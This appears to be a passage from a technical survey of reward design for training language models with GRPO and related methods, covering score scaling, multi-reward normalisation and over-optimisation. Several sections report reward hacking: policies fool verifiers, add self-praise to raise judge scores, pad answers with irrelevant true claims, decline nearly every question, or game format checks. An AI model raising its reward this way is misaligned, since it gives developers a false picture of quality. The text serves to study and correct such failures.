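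Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to length. The model trained on GRM-llama-3B wrote an average of 710 words per answer, up from 194 before training. Judges tend to favour long answers, but the human raters found these too wordy.

The people rated only a sample of the answers that GPT-4 rated, so the choice of questions may account for some of the difference. The published overall human rating for the PrefBERT model also appears to be wrong, because it is 3.36, which is lower than the model's rating on any of the three sources. The ratings for the individual sources don't have this problem, and all three show the same reversal.

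## Why can a model be trained on a score with an arbitrary scale?

A developer can train a policy on a score with an arbitrary scale because common training algorithms compare each answer only with other answers to the same question. Adding 0.2 to every score, or halving every score, doesn't change the result of that comparison. But the scale matters when a developer adds several rewards together, because the reward with the most widely spread scores can outweigh the others.

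### How scores become advantages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind. It takes the scores of all the answers sampled for one question, called a group, and computes each answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's mean score, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where rᵢ is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's mean and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The scores affect training only through these advantages.

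Suppose exact match scores four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. A judge scores the same answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are again 1, −1, −1 and 1. The policy gets the same update from both, although the mean rewards differ.

If this judge always gives correct answers 0.8 and wrong answers 0.6, a training run that uses its scores and one that uses exact match will stay identical as long as they sample the same answers. Once the policy in both runs answers 90% of the questions correctly, its mean reward is 0.9 on exact match and 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78 from the judge.

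The judge's scores in this example are the exact-match scores multiplied by 0.2, plus 0.6. To prove the general case, replace every score r in a group by ar + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes ar̄ + b, so b cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The standard deviation becomes as, so a cancels in the division:

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{a(r_i - \bar r)}{a s} = A_i.$$

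The values of a and b can differ from question to question, as *ViRA* (2026) also proves. A judge can therefore score one question leniently and the next severely without affecting training, provided that it scores all answers to the same question on the same scale. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested four such transformations on stored groups of answers and found no systematic change in the training coefficients.

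Developers often add a small constant to the denominator, as Fu and colleagues do with their rubric scores, to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are equal. The scale then has a slight effect. A constant of 0.01, for instance, would shrink the advantages in the example from 1 to 0.98 for exact match and to 0.91 for the judge. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves that the advantages within a group stay proportional, so the constant changes only the size of the group's update.

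### Same order, different training

Two reward functions can rank answers in the same order and still train the policy differently. The table gives the advantages for two invented sets of scores.

| Answer | First score | Advantage | Second score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.1 | −0.59 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.82 |

If one reward function scores three answers 1, 0.9 and 0, GRPO reinforces the middle answer because 0.9 is above the mean of 0.63. If another scores them 1, 0.1 and 0, GRPO discourages that answer because 0.1 is below the mean of 0.37. The proof doesn't cover this case, because multiplying the first set of scores by a and adding b can't produce the second. Keeping 1 and 0 in place requires a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the middle score at 0.9.

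This makes the size of partial credit important. Suppose a group scored with Ahmadi and colleagues' reward for word problems contains one exact match (3 points), one near miss and one answer that is far off (−1.5). If the near miss is within 10% of the reference, it gets 0.9, which is above the group's mean of 0.8, so GRPO would slightly reinforce it. If it is only within 20%, it gets 0.5, which is below the group's mean, now 0.67, so GRPO would discourage it. A developer may not have intended the cutoff between reinforced and discouraged answers to fall there, and it moves when the other answers in the group change.

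When a group has just two answers, their advantages depend only on which one scored higher. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two scores. A pair scored 0.80 and 0.81 gives the same advantages as a pair scored 0 and 1.

Larger groups can magnify tiny differences even more. *ViRA* considers a group in which one answer scores slightly lower than all the others. In a group of 12, that answer gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the gap is. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. So if a judge scores 12 equally good answers and gives eleven of them 0.80 and one 0.79 by chance, GRPO discourages the 0.79 answer more strongly than that wrong answer.

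Exact match avoids this problem because it gives all 12 correct answers a score of 1, so their advantages are all zero. For the same reason, the policy learns nothing from exact match on a question it always gets wrong, whereas a judge may still give those wrong answers different scores that the policy can learn from.

### Training without the standard deviation

Some developers leave out the division. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, note that a variant called Dr. GRPO and the DeepSeek-V3.2 model both use

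$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Adding a constant to every score still has no effect, but multiplying every score by a constant *a* now multiplies every advantage by *a*. In the first example, exact match gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, while the judge gives 0.1 and −0.1. Both push the policy in the same direction, but the judge's push is one-fifth as strong.

If the scores are smaller by the same factor on every question, the developer can compensate by dividing all the advantages in the batch by the same number. If the factor differs between questions, the questions on which the judge spreads its scores more widely have more influence on training. That helps if the wider spread reflects larger differences in quality, but not if the judge uses more of the scale for some subjects.

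The reward scale can also affect how much weight the policy gives to the penalty that many developers add to stop it from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the one it started from. If rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, multiplying them all by 10 makes the penalty one-tenth as important relative to the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the balance the same.

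Dividing by the standard deviation can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a reward with a bonus for varied answers, under which the policy should keep producing two different answers. The division shifted the predicted balance between the two answers by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters, trained with the division, ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

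### Reward models have no fixed zero

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to question x does not change the predicted preferences. Each question can have its own constant, which makes averages across questions hard to interpret. In the invented example below, two reward models score answers from policies A and B. The second model's rewards are 4 lower than the first model's on question 1 and 5 higher on question 2.

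| | First reward model: A | First reward model: B | Second reward model: A | Second reward model: B | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Question 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| **Mean** | **1** | **−0.5** | **1.5** | **0** | |

The two models predict the same preferences, so no amount of data comparing answers to the same question could show which is right. Yet policy B's mean reward is −0.5 under the first model and 0 under the second, and we can't tell from either number whether B's answers are good. Rewards are also higher on question 1 under the first model but on question 2 under the second, so we can't tell which question the policies answered better.

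Both policies answered both questions, so the constants cancel and policy A leads by 1.5 under both models. If A had answered only question 1 and B only question 2, A would lead by 5 under the first model and trail by 4 under the second. A difference between mean rewards is therefore meaningful only if the policies answered the same questions in the same proportions.

GRPO doesn't need rewards to have a fixed zero, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes c(x), the offset for each question. Two reward models that differ only in this offset would therefore give the policy the same advantages. A trained reward model does have some offset for each question, but the preference data don't determine it, so it may depend on details of the model and its training.

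### When two reward functions are equivalent

Researchers studied this freedom in reward functions long before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding certain bonuses to a reward, a method called potential-based shaping, does not change which behaviour is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses potential-based shaping to define when two reward functions are equivalent.

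Suppose an agent moves from state s to state s′ by taking action a. Shaping assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A robot's potential might rise as it approaches its charger, so it gets a bonus for moving closer and a penalty for moving away. Over a sequence of steps, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The discounted bonuses therefore add up to

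$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. The robot can't earn extra reward by taking a detour, so its best route stays the same.

A language model that gives a single answer is a very short version of this process. The question is the starting state, the whole answer is the action, and the process then ends. Shaping changes the reward to

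$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \Phi(x),$$

which is a shift for each question, just like c(x) in the Bradley–Terry model.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in tasks without a time limit, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two behaviours by average reward only if both have the same distribution of starting states. For language models, the corresponding condition is that both policies answer the same mix of questions, as in the example above.

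Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if one can be turned into the other by shaping and multiplying by a positive number. Equivalent functions have the same best policies, but functions that share a best policy aren't always equivalent and can still train a model differently. For example, if three answers score 1, 0.9 and 0 under one function and 1, 0.1 and 0 under another, the first answer is best under both, but GRPO treats the middle answer differently.

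#### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues also developed the EPIC distance, which measures how far two reward functions are from being equivalent. It first removes any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the remaining rewards and converts it to

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. For single answers, removing the shaping means subtracting each question's average reward. On the four answers in the first example, exact match and the judge have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. The two sets of scores (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) have a correlation of 0.65 and a distance of 0.42.

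EPIC compares reward functions but doesn't convert their scores. Converting a judge's 0.8 into an exact-match score would require the shift and scale between the two functions, which EPIC discards. An EPIC distance of 0 means the functions favour the same behaviour, even if one averages 0.5 and the other 0.7.

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward an agent loses under one reward function by following the best policy for another. The limit shrinks to 0 as the distance between the two functions does, but it holds only if the sample used to measure that distance covers the situations those policies encounter.

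Such coverage can be hard to achieve. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a grid with 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. They developed a distance between reward functions that is less sensitive to missing moves. The problem is likely to be worse for language models, because any sample contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Two reward functions may agree on ordinary answers but disagree on the unusual ones that a policy discovers in training.

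#### What the data can and can't determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what different kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, leave undetermined about a reward function, and whether the missing information matters for a given use. In the paper's terms, GRPO tolerates the unknown constant for each question, but averaging rewards over different sets of questions does not.

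If people always choose the better of two answers, their choices show only the order of the answers. Three answers with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 would then produce the same data as three with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0. If people sometimes disagree, how often they do so also shows how far apart the scores are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the best answer over the middle one 52% of the time with the first set of scores and 71% with the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the spacing this way depends heavily on people's errors following the assumed formula.

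Choices between gambles can also reveal the spacing between rewards. A developer could ask whether someone would rather have the middle answer for certain or a 50% chance each of the best and the worst. The gamble has an average reward of 0.5. If the middle answer's reward is 0.9, the person should choose that answer, and if it is 0.1, the person should choose the gamble.

Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons between sequences with different starting states, which leave only one constant undetermined for all the starting states together. In principle, developers could therefore link the scales of different questions by asking people to compare an answer to one question with an answer to another. Preference data that compare only answers to the same question can't provide that link.

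### Why scale matters when developers add rewards

Shifting or stretching the total of several rewards still doesn't affect GRPO, but stretching only one of the rewards changes how much it contributes to the total. This is why *Qwen-AgentWorld* rescales its program's result to roughly match the judge's range of 5 to 25. If the weights are 0.9 for the judge and 0.1 for the program, passing the program's check would add only 0.1 points without the rescaling, instead of 2.5.

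The developers wanted the program's verdict as an objective check, because the policy had learned to raise the judge's scores by adding self-praise, such as a statement that the operation had completed successfully. But matching the two rewards' ranges doesn't guarantee that the verdict has a fixed influence, because its influence also depends on how widely each reward's scores spread within the group. The table shows two invented groups of four predictions with the same program verdicts.

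| Prediction | Program's check | Judge, close scores | Total | Advantage | Judge, spread-out scores | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 19 | 17.1 | −1.53 | 10 | 9.0 | −1.54 |
| 2 | Pass | 20 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 15 | 16.0 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Pass | 20 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 20 | 20.5 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Fail | 21 | 18.9 | −0.25 | 25 | 22.5 | 1.06 |

When the judge's scores are close together, the program's score determines which predictions GRPO reinforces, even though its weight is only 0.1. When the judge's scores are spread out, GRPO most strongly reinforces a prediction that failed the check and discourages one that passed. The ranges and weights are the same in both groups.

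Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for this influence. If the parts of a reward are uncorrelated, the correlation between part k and the advantage is

$$\frac{s_k}{s},$$

where s_k is the standard deviation of that part, including its weight, and s is the standard deviation of the total. In the table, the program's correlation with the advantage is 0.89 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. If every prediction passes the check, or every one fails, the program has no influence at all.

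When every answer in a group gets the same main reward, the other rewards alone determine the advantages. Suppose all the answers are wrong and each gets a main reward C plus a small bonus λb for format or some other quality. GRPO removes C by subtracting the group mean, and λ by dividing by the standard deviation. Reducing the bonus's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore wouldn't reduce its influence in such a group, apart from the effect of any small constant in the denominator. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a result of this kind for agents that fail every attempt at a task.

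Ichihara and colleagues showed how one reward can dominate training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability (jReadability). In one example, the model trained with GRPO returned English text, which scored 0.99 for readability. In a training run with another model, the readability scores consistently varied more than the accuracy scores, which would give readability more influence.

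The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so the developer can shift or rescale each reward independently without changing the result. The table gives the scores on a separate test set, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's translations to those of the untrained model.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
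|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO (no standard deviation) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO had the highest sum of the two rewards, 1.50 compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO, but the judge rated its translations lowest. Dr. GRPO had a similar problem, since leaving out the standard deviation doesn't stop the more variable reward from dominating the sum.

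### Normalising each reward separately

NVIDIA's GDPO (Liu et al.) also computes a separate advantage for each reward. It then adds these advantages and rescales the sum across the whole batch, so that the result doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO computes advantages separately for each reward, which preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a task has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the policy gives two answers, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other answer earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives advantages twice as large when it earns both. GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction, though. Liu and colleagues write that it gives non-zero advantages to a group of three answers in which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. But if the rewards have equal weights, the two sets of advantages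 cancel exactly.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. One reward ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the calls were correct. Another was either 0 or 1 and measured their format. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
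| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the policy never learned the format. One possible reason is that the format reward has only a sixth of the correctness reward's range. When all the calls in a group are equally correct, differences in format produce large advantages with the division but only small ones without it.

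Separate normalisation makes a developer's weights mean the same thing in every group, but it can magnify noise. In the first group of the *Qwen-AgentWorld* example, the judge's scores differed by only 1 or 2 points out of 25. Normalising the two rewards separately and weighting them 9 to 1 would reinforce prediction 4 most strongly, although it failed the program's check. If the judge's small differences are unreliable, GRPO's original result may be better.

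Reward weights also don't fully control what the policy learns. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%.

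Verma had less success with separate normalisation. He trained a search agent on five rewards, which covered whether the answer was correct, whether it was grounded in sources, cost, redundancy and the agent's actions. He developed his method himself and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's, though both are called GDPO. None of its four versions beat his earlier agent, which learned from a single combined reward. One version was unstable, one ran out of memory, and the last learned nothing in about 250 steps.

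Verma blames correlations between the rewards. An agent that searches more tends to find better evidence but also costs more, so the separate advantages for correctness and cost can cancel. Normalising the rewards separately may also have given cost and redundancy too much influence. Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each of five uncorrelated, equally weighted rewards a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the total advantage.

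These runs are weak evidence against NVIDIA's method because the four versions differed in more than their normalisation, and Verma didn't measure the best results of the first two. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's GDPO to train a search agent, so the method is at least usable for this kind of task. In Verma's more successful agent, the rewards for good search behaviour also depended on correctness, much as the length reward did in Liu and colleagues' work.

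## Does a higher reward mean better answers?

A rising reward shows that a policy's answers are improving if the reward function ranks better answers higher, including among the answers the policy gives after training. Developers usually check this ranking on answers from existing models, but training can lead the policy to give answers that nobody has checked.

### Where a rise in the mean can come from

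The mean reward is qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀, where q is the share of correct answers, m₁ is their mean score, and m₀ is the lower mean score of wrong answers. If m₁ and m₀ both stay the same, the mean reward can rise only if q rises. For example, if a judge gives correct answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.4 (invented values), a rise in mean reward from 0.65 to 0.80 means that q has grown from 50% to 80%.

But training can change m₀ as well. If half the answers are still correct but the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers, which now average 0.7, the mean also rises from 0.65 to 0.80. If the wrong answers average 0.8 and only 40% of the answers are correct, the mean is 0.84, so the reward has risen even though the policy got worse. In both cases the judge still scores correct answers higher than wrong ones on average, but it compares old and new answers incorrectly, because it scores a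 new wrong answer far above an equally wrong old one.

When quality comes in degrees, the mean reward can rise while answers get worse on average, even if the reward function ranks every answer correctly. Suppose users would rate half of a policy's answers 10 out of 10 and the other half 0, and the reward function scores these answers 1 and 0. After training, users would rate every answer 4, and the reward function scores each one 0.8. The ranking is still correct, but the mean reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 while the mean rating has fallen from 5 to 4. To prevent this, the reward function has to space its scores roughly as users would, as well as rank the answers correctly.

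For exact match, m₀ is close to zero when precision is high, so a large rise is hard to explain without more correct answers. With a verifier that has 99% precision and at least 86% recall, a policy that scores 0.50 before training gets at most 0.50/0.86, or 58%, of its answers right. If it scores 0.70 afterwards, at least 69% are right, so it must have improved by at least 11 points. If it scores only 0.55, as few as 54% may be right, so the policy might only have learned to write its answers in a form the verifier accepts.

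### Gains that show up on separate tests

Rewards for checkable answers have often led to real improvements. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions, two in mathematics and one in general science, and tested the trained models on separate benchmarks. They averaged scores across six mathematics benchmarks for the mathematics sets and used GPQA-Diamond, a collection of difficult science questions, for the science set.

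The experiments compared a rule-based verifier with hybrid verifiers, in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. The table gives the result of the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) from each run.

| Training questions | Before training | Rules alone | Hybrid, no sign of reward hacking | Hybrid with a fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
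| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Training with rewards from the rules alone raised accuracy on all three tests, by 14 to 18 points in mathematics and 5 in science. The rules reject many correct answers, especially in science, but rarely accept wrong ones, so the policy could increase its reward mainly by answering correctly more often.

On DeepScaleR, the first hybrid verifier raised average accuracy by another 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. It used a small reasoning model with no verifier training. More than a third of the gain in the average came from one benchmark, AIME24, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and although Huang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each, a gain on so few problems may not carry over to others. Accuracy on the other five benchmarks also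 rose, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

In the other two rows, the successful hybrid used general-verifier, a small trained model. The same model left Aggarwal and colleagues' policy worse than before when the answers were mathematical objects, so a verifier that works on one kind of question can fail on another. The science gain over the rules is also uncertain, because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions and 3.6 points is about seven of them.

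### When the reward and independent verdicts part

The runs in the last column used a verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned from the small reasoning model that worked in the first hybrid. In static tests on answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. When used as a reward, however, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the original model.

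To find out why, the researchers compared the training reward with an independent check. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them and used GPT-4o to check whether the answers matched the references. If the verifier is accurate, its mean reward should stay close to GPT-4o's, as it did for the rules and the first hybrid verifier.

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the share of answers GPT-4o accepted stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the reward surged, while GPT-4o accepted fewer and fewer answers towards the end of the run. Benchmark accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had found outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and each accepted output made similar ones more likely. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving its answers as intended.

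The reward and GPT-4o's verdicts also diverged on the other two sets of questions, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on general science, where the gap reached roughly 0.2. Even the best checkpoint from the general science run scored 0.5 points lower on GPQA-Diamond than the untrained model.

The figure of 55.6 for DeepScaleR makes the run look better than it was, because it comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmarks. A developer who had only the training reward would see the highest values after the surge, and would probably keep a checkpoint from when the answers were getting worse.

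The static test couldn't predict this because it contained only ordinary answers, which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written while trying to solve the problems. Huang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the verifier on answers from the same model. Neither set contained the kind of output that the policy later learned to produce, so the verifier's accuracy on them was weak evidence of how it would treat that output.

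GPT-4o's verdicts could have the same weakness, since people checked them on ordinary answers too. But benchmark scores fell at the same time, which supports GPT-4o's verdicts over the verifier's.

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem when they repeated the DeepScaleR run with xVerify-3B-Ia, a more robust verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The gap between its reward and GPT-4o's verdicts never exceeded 0.004 and didn't grow. Accuracy on AIME24 reached 21.7% in the final steps, compared with 17.8% for the best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned verifier.

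Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more opportunity to influence the verifier, because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning before the verdict. One run can't establish this, and xVerify-3B-Ia is also twice the size of the fine-tuned verifier and was trained on different data.

The original small reasoning model showed no sign of reward hacking, but the researchers often succeeded when they deliberately tried to mislead it. They think their policy wasn't capable enough to find these weaknesses during training. If so, a verifier that works well with a weaker policy may not remain accurate when training a stronger one.

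### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described the same pattern for reward models several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, who couldn't rate every answer throughout training. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

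They called this over-optimisation. A higher reward can mean better answers early in a run and worse ones later, even though the reward function hasn't changed. The same pattern has since appeared with language models that check answers against a reference, as in Huang and colleagues' runs.

In another example, Ackermann and colleagues trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school mathematics problems and used a larger model as the judge. They gave the judge the correct answer to every problem, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed. A reference answer therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking if the policy can get the judge to ignore it.

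A reward model learns from pairs of answers that the policy produced before training. As training changes the policy, the reward model increasingly has to score answers unlike any it learned from.

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers and updating the reward model, but this is expensive. A more common remedy is to penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, which keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty also limits what the policy can learn. Ackermann and colleagues note that it slows training and may not improve the results, and that some developers have stopped using it with rule-based rewards.

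They propose a different penalty, based on the idea that a wrongly high score is often a narrow peak. If a judge gives a wrong answer a high score because of some quirk in its wording, a small change to the wording may bring the score back down. True quality rarely changes so abruptly. They therefore train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R\big] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2,$$

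where the first term is the mean reward and ∇J is the gradient, which measures how steeply the mean reward changes with the policy's weights. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy sitting on the slope of a narrow peak has a large gradient, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions.

In the run with the small policy, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge. With the penalty, the true reward didn't collapse and ended higher. A developer might also use a sudden rise in the gradient as a warning sign, though the rise could have other causes.

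The proof behind the method treats answers as points in a continuous space, but a language model's answers are sequences of separate words. The proof also doesn't rule out the policy settling in a broad, flat region where the reward is wrong. A reward function that measures the wrong thing could easily have such regions, because it may give high scores to a whole class of poor answers.

### Correct verdicts on the wrong thing

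A reward can also rise without the answers getting better even when the reward function makes no mistakes. It may correctly check whether claims are true or instructions were followed, but not measure other things the user wanted.

#### True but irrelevant claims

The FactGRPO reward, one of the five factuality rewards that Amatya and colleagues compared, gives points for supported claims. In their version, a correctly formatted answer gets

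$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + 0.1\,w,$$

where T is the number of claims, S is the number that search results support, and w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is supposed to keep the answer relevant.

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and five have support. The first term of the reward is 5/11, or 0.45. If the policy adds ten true but general statements about the person's profession, the first term rises to 15/21, or 0.71. The biography is no more informative about the person, and the loss of relevance can lower the reward by at most 0.1.

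Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a policy wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer got 0.93 from the first term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the policy instead described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, and that answer got 0.67.

The FactGRPO policy made supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and biographies with more of these claims tended to get higher rewards. Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. But policies trained with other methods made such claims about as often, unless they answered in single words. Across the methods that produced long answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies (36% to 46%) contained such claims, so FactGRPO is at the bottom of the range.

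The reward clearly encourages adding irrelevant claims, but these figures don't show that the policy learned to do so. The run was also short, with about a tenth of the original training steps, and its mean reward hardly rose. The 36% may also be too high, because it depends on a language model's labels. When two people checked a sample, their agreed verdicts confirmed only 55% of the claims the model had labelled irrelevant.

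#### Credit for declining

KnowRL's reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, attempting the question earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

Declining earns a reward of 1, which is more than the expected reward for answering whenever p, the probability of answering correctly, is below 2/3. Suppose a policy attempts every question and gets 30% right, for an average reward of −0.1. If it declines every question instead, its average reward rises to 1, but the share of questions it answers correctly falls to zero.

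Something close to this happened in four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, where the policies declined to answer 97–100% of the questions in the final fifth of training. In one run, the rate rose from 7% in the first fifth to 97% in the last. The published KnowRL checkpoint also declined far more often than the model it came from.

A fifth run, with extra preparation before reinforcement learning and a lower learning rate, kept the share of declined questions at about 0.2%. Its mean reward, which also included points for format and supported facts, was around −0.64. Under the same reward, a policy that always declined would score higher than this run, getting at least 0 even with the worst format score.

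Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Where a wrong answer could do a lot of harm, as in medicine, a policy should decline when it is unsure, and a threshold of 2/3 may even be too low. A developer can set the threshold by changing the credit for declining. If that credit is d, declining has the higher expected reward when p is below (1 + d)/3, so a credit of 0 lowers the threshold to 1/3. A rising reward can mean more correct answers, fewer attempts or both, so the developer has to check the two rates separately.

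#### Instructions followed at the expense of the answer

Programs can easily check some instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers use these checks as a reward. It uses the benchmark IFBench, which adds such an instruction to an ordinary request and scores only whether the answer follows that instruction.

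In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a request and include exactly five numbers. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Three judges rated the quality of this answer 2.00 out of 10 on average. Without the instruction to include five numbers, the model's answer to the same request averaged 9.33.

Yoon and colleagues then trained three models, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of five settings. The reward was the share of instructions that an answer followed. Averaged over the five settings, the share of IFBench answers that passed rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while their quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The pass rate rose most and quality fell most on instructions about individual words, on which the models had done worst.

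The quality ratings come from a judge, so they have weaknesses of their own. But the policies also did worse on most measures from three other benchmarks, which use rubrics to check a wider range of requirements. Training raised only 14 of the 45 scores, though the larger Qwen model in reasoning mode improved on several of these measures.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on requests where the policy's answer had failed before training and passed afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points where the answer had passed both times, even though the policy didn't need to change those answers to keep its reward.

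Yoon and colleagues tried several ways to protect quality. One was to add a bonus for answers that the starting model would be likely to give to the request alone, without the added instruction. An answer such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would get little of this bonus. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Training | Instructions followed | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 |
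| Instruction checks | 41.44% | 2.16 |
| Checks, with a strong penalty for leaving the starting policy | 23.00% | 3.98 |
| Checks, with a bonus for likely answers | 36.78% | 1.91 |
| Checks, with a bonus within limits (CALIF) | 28.78% | 4.01 |

The strong penalty preserved quality, but the policy barely learned to follow more instructions. The bonus for likely answers made quality even worse. A language model assigns high probability to repeated text, so the policy learned to repeat itself, and its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 on average. Likelihood may have been a reasonable sign of quality among the starting model's answers, but it stopped being one once the policy was rewarded for increasing it.

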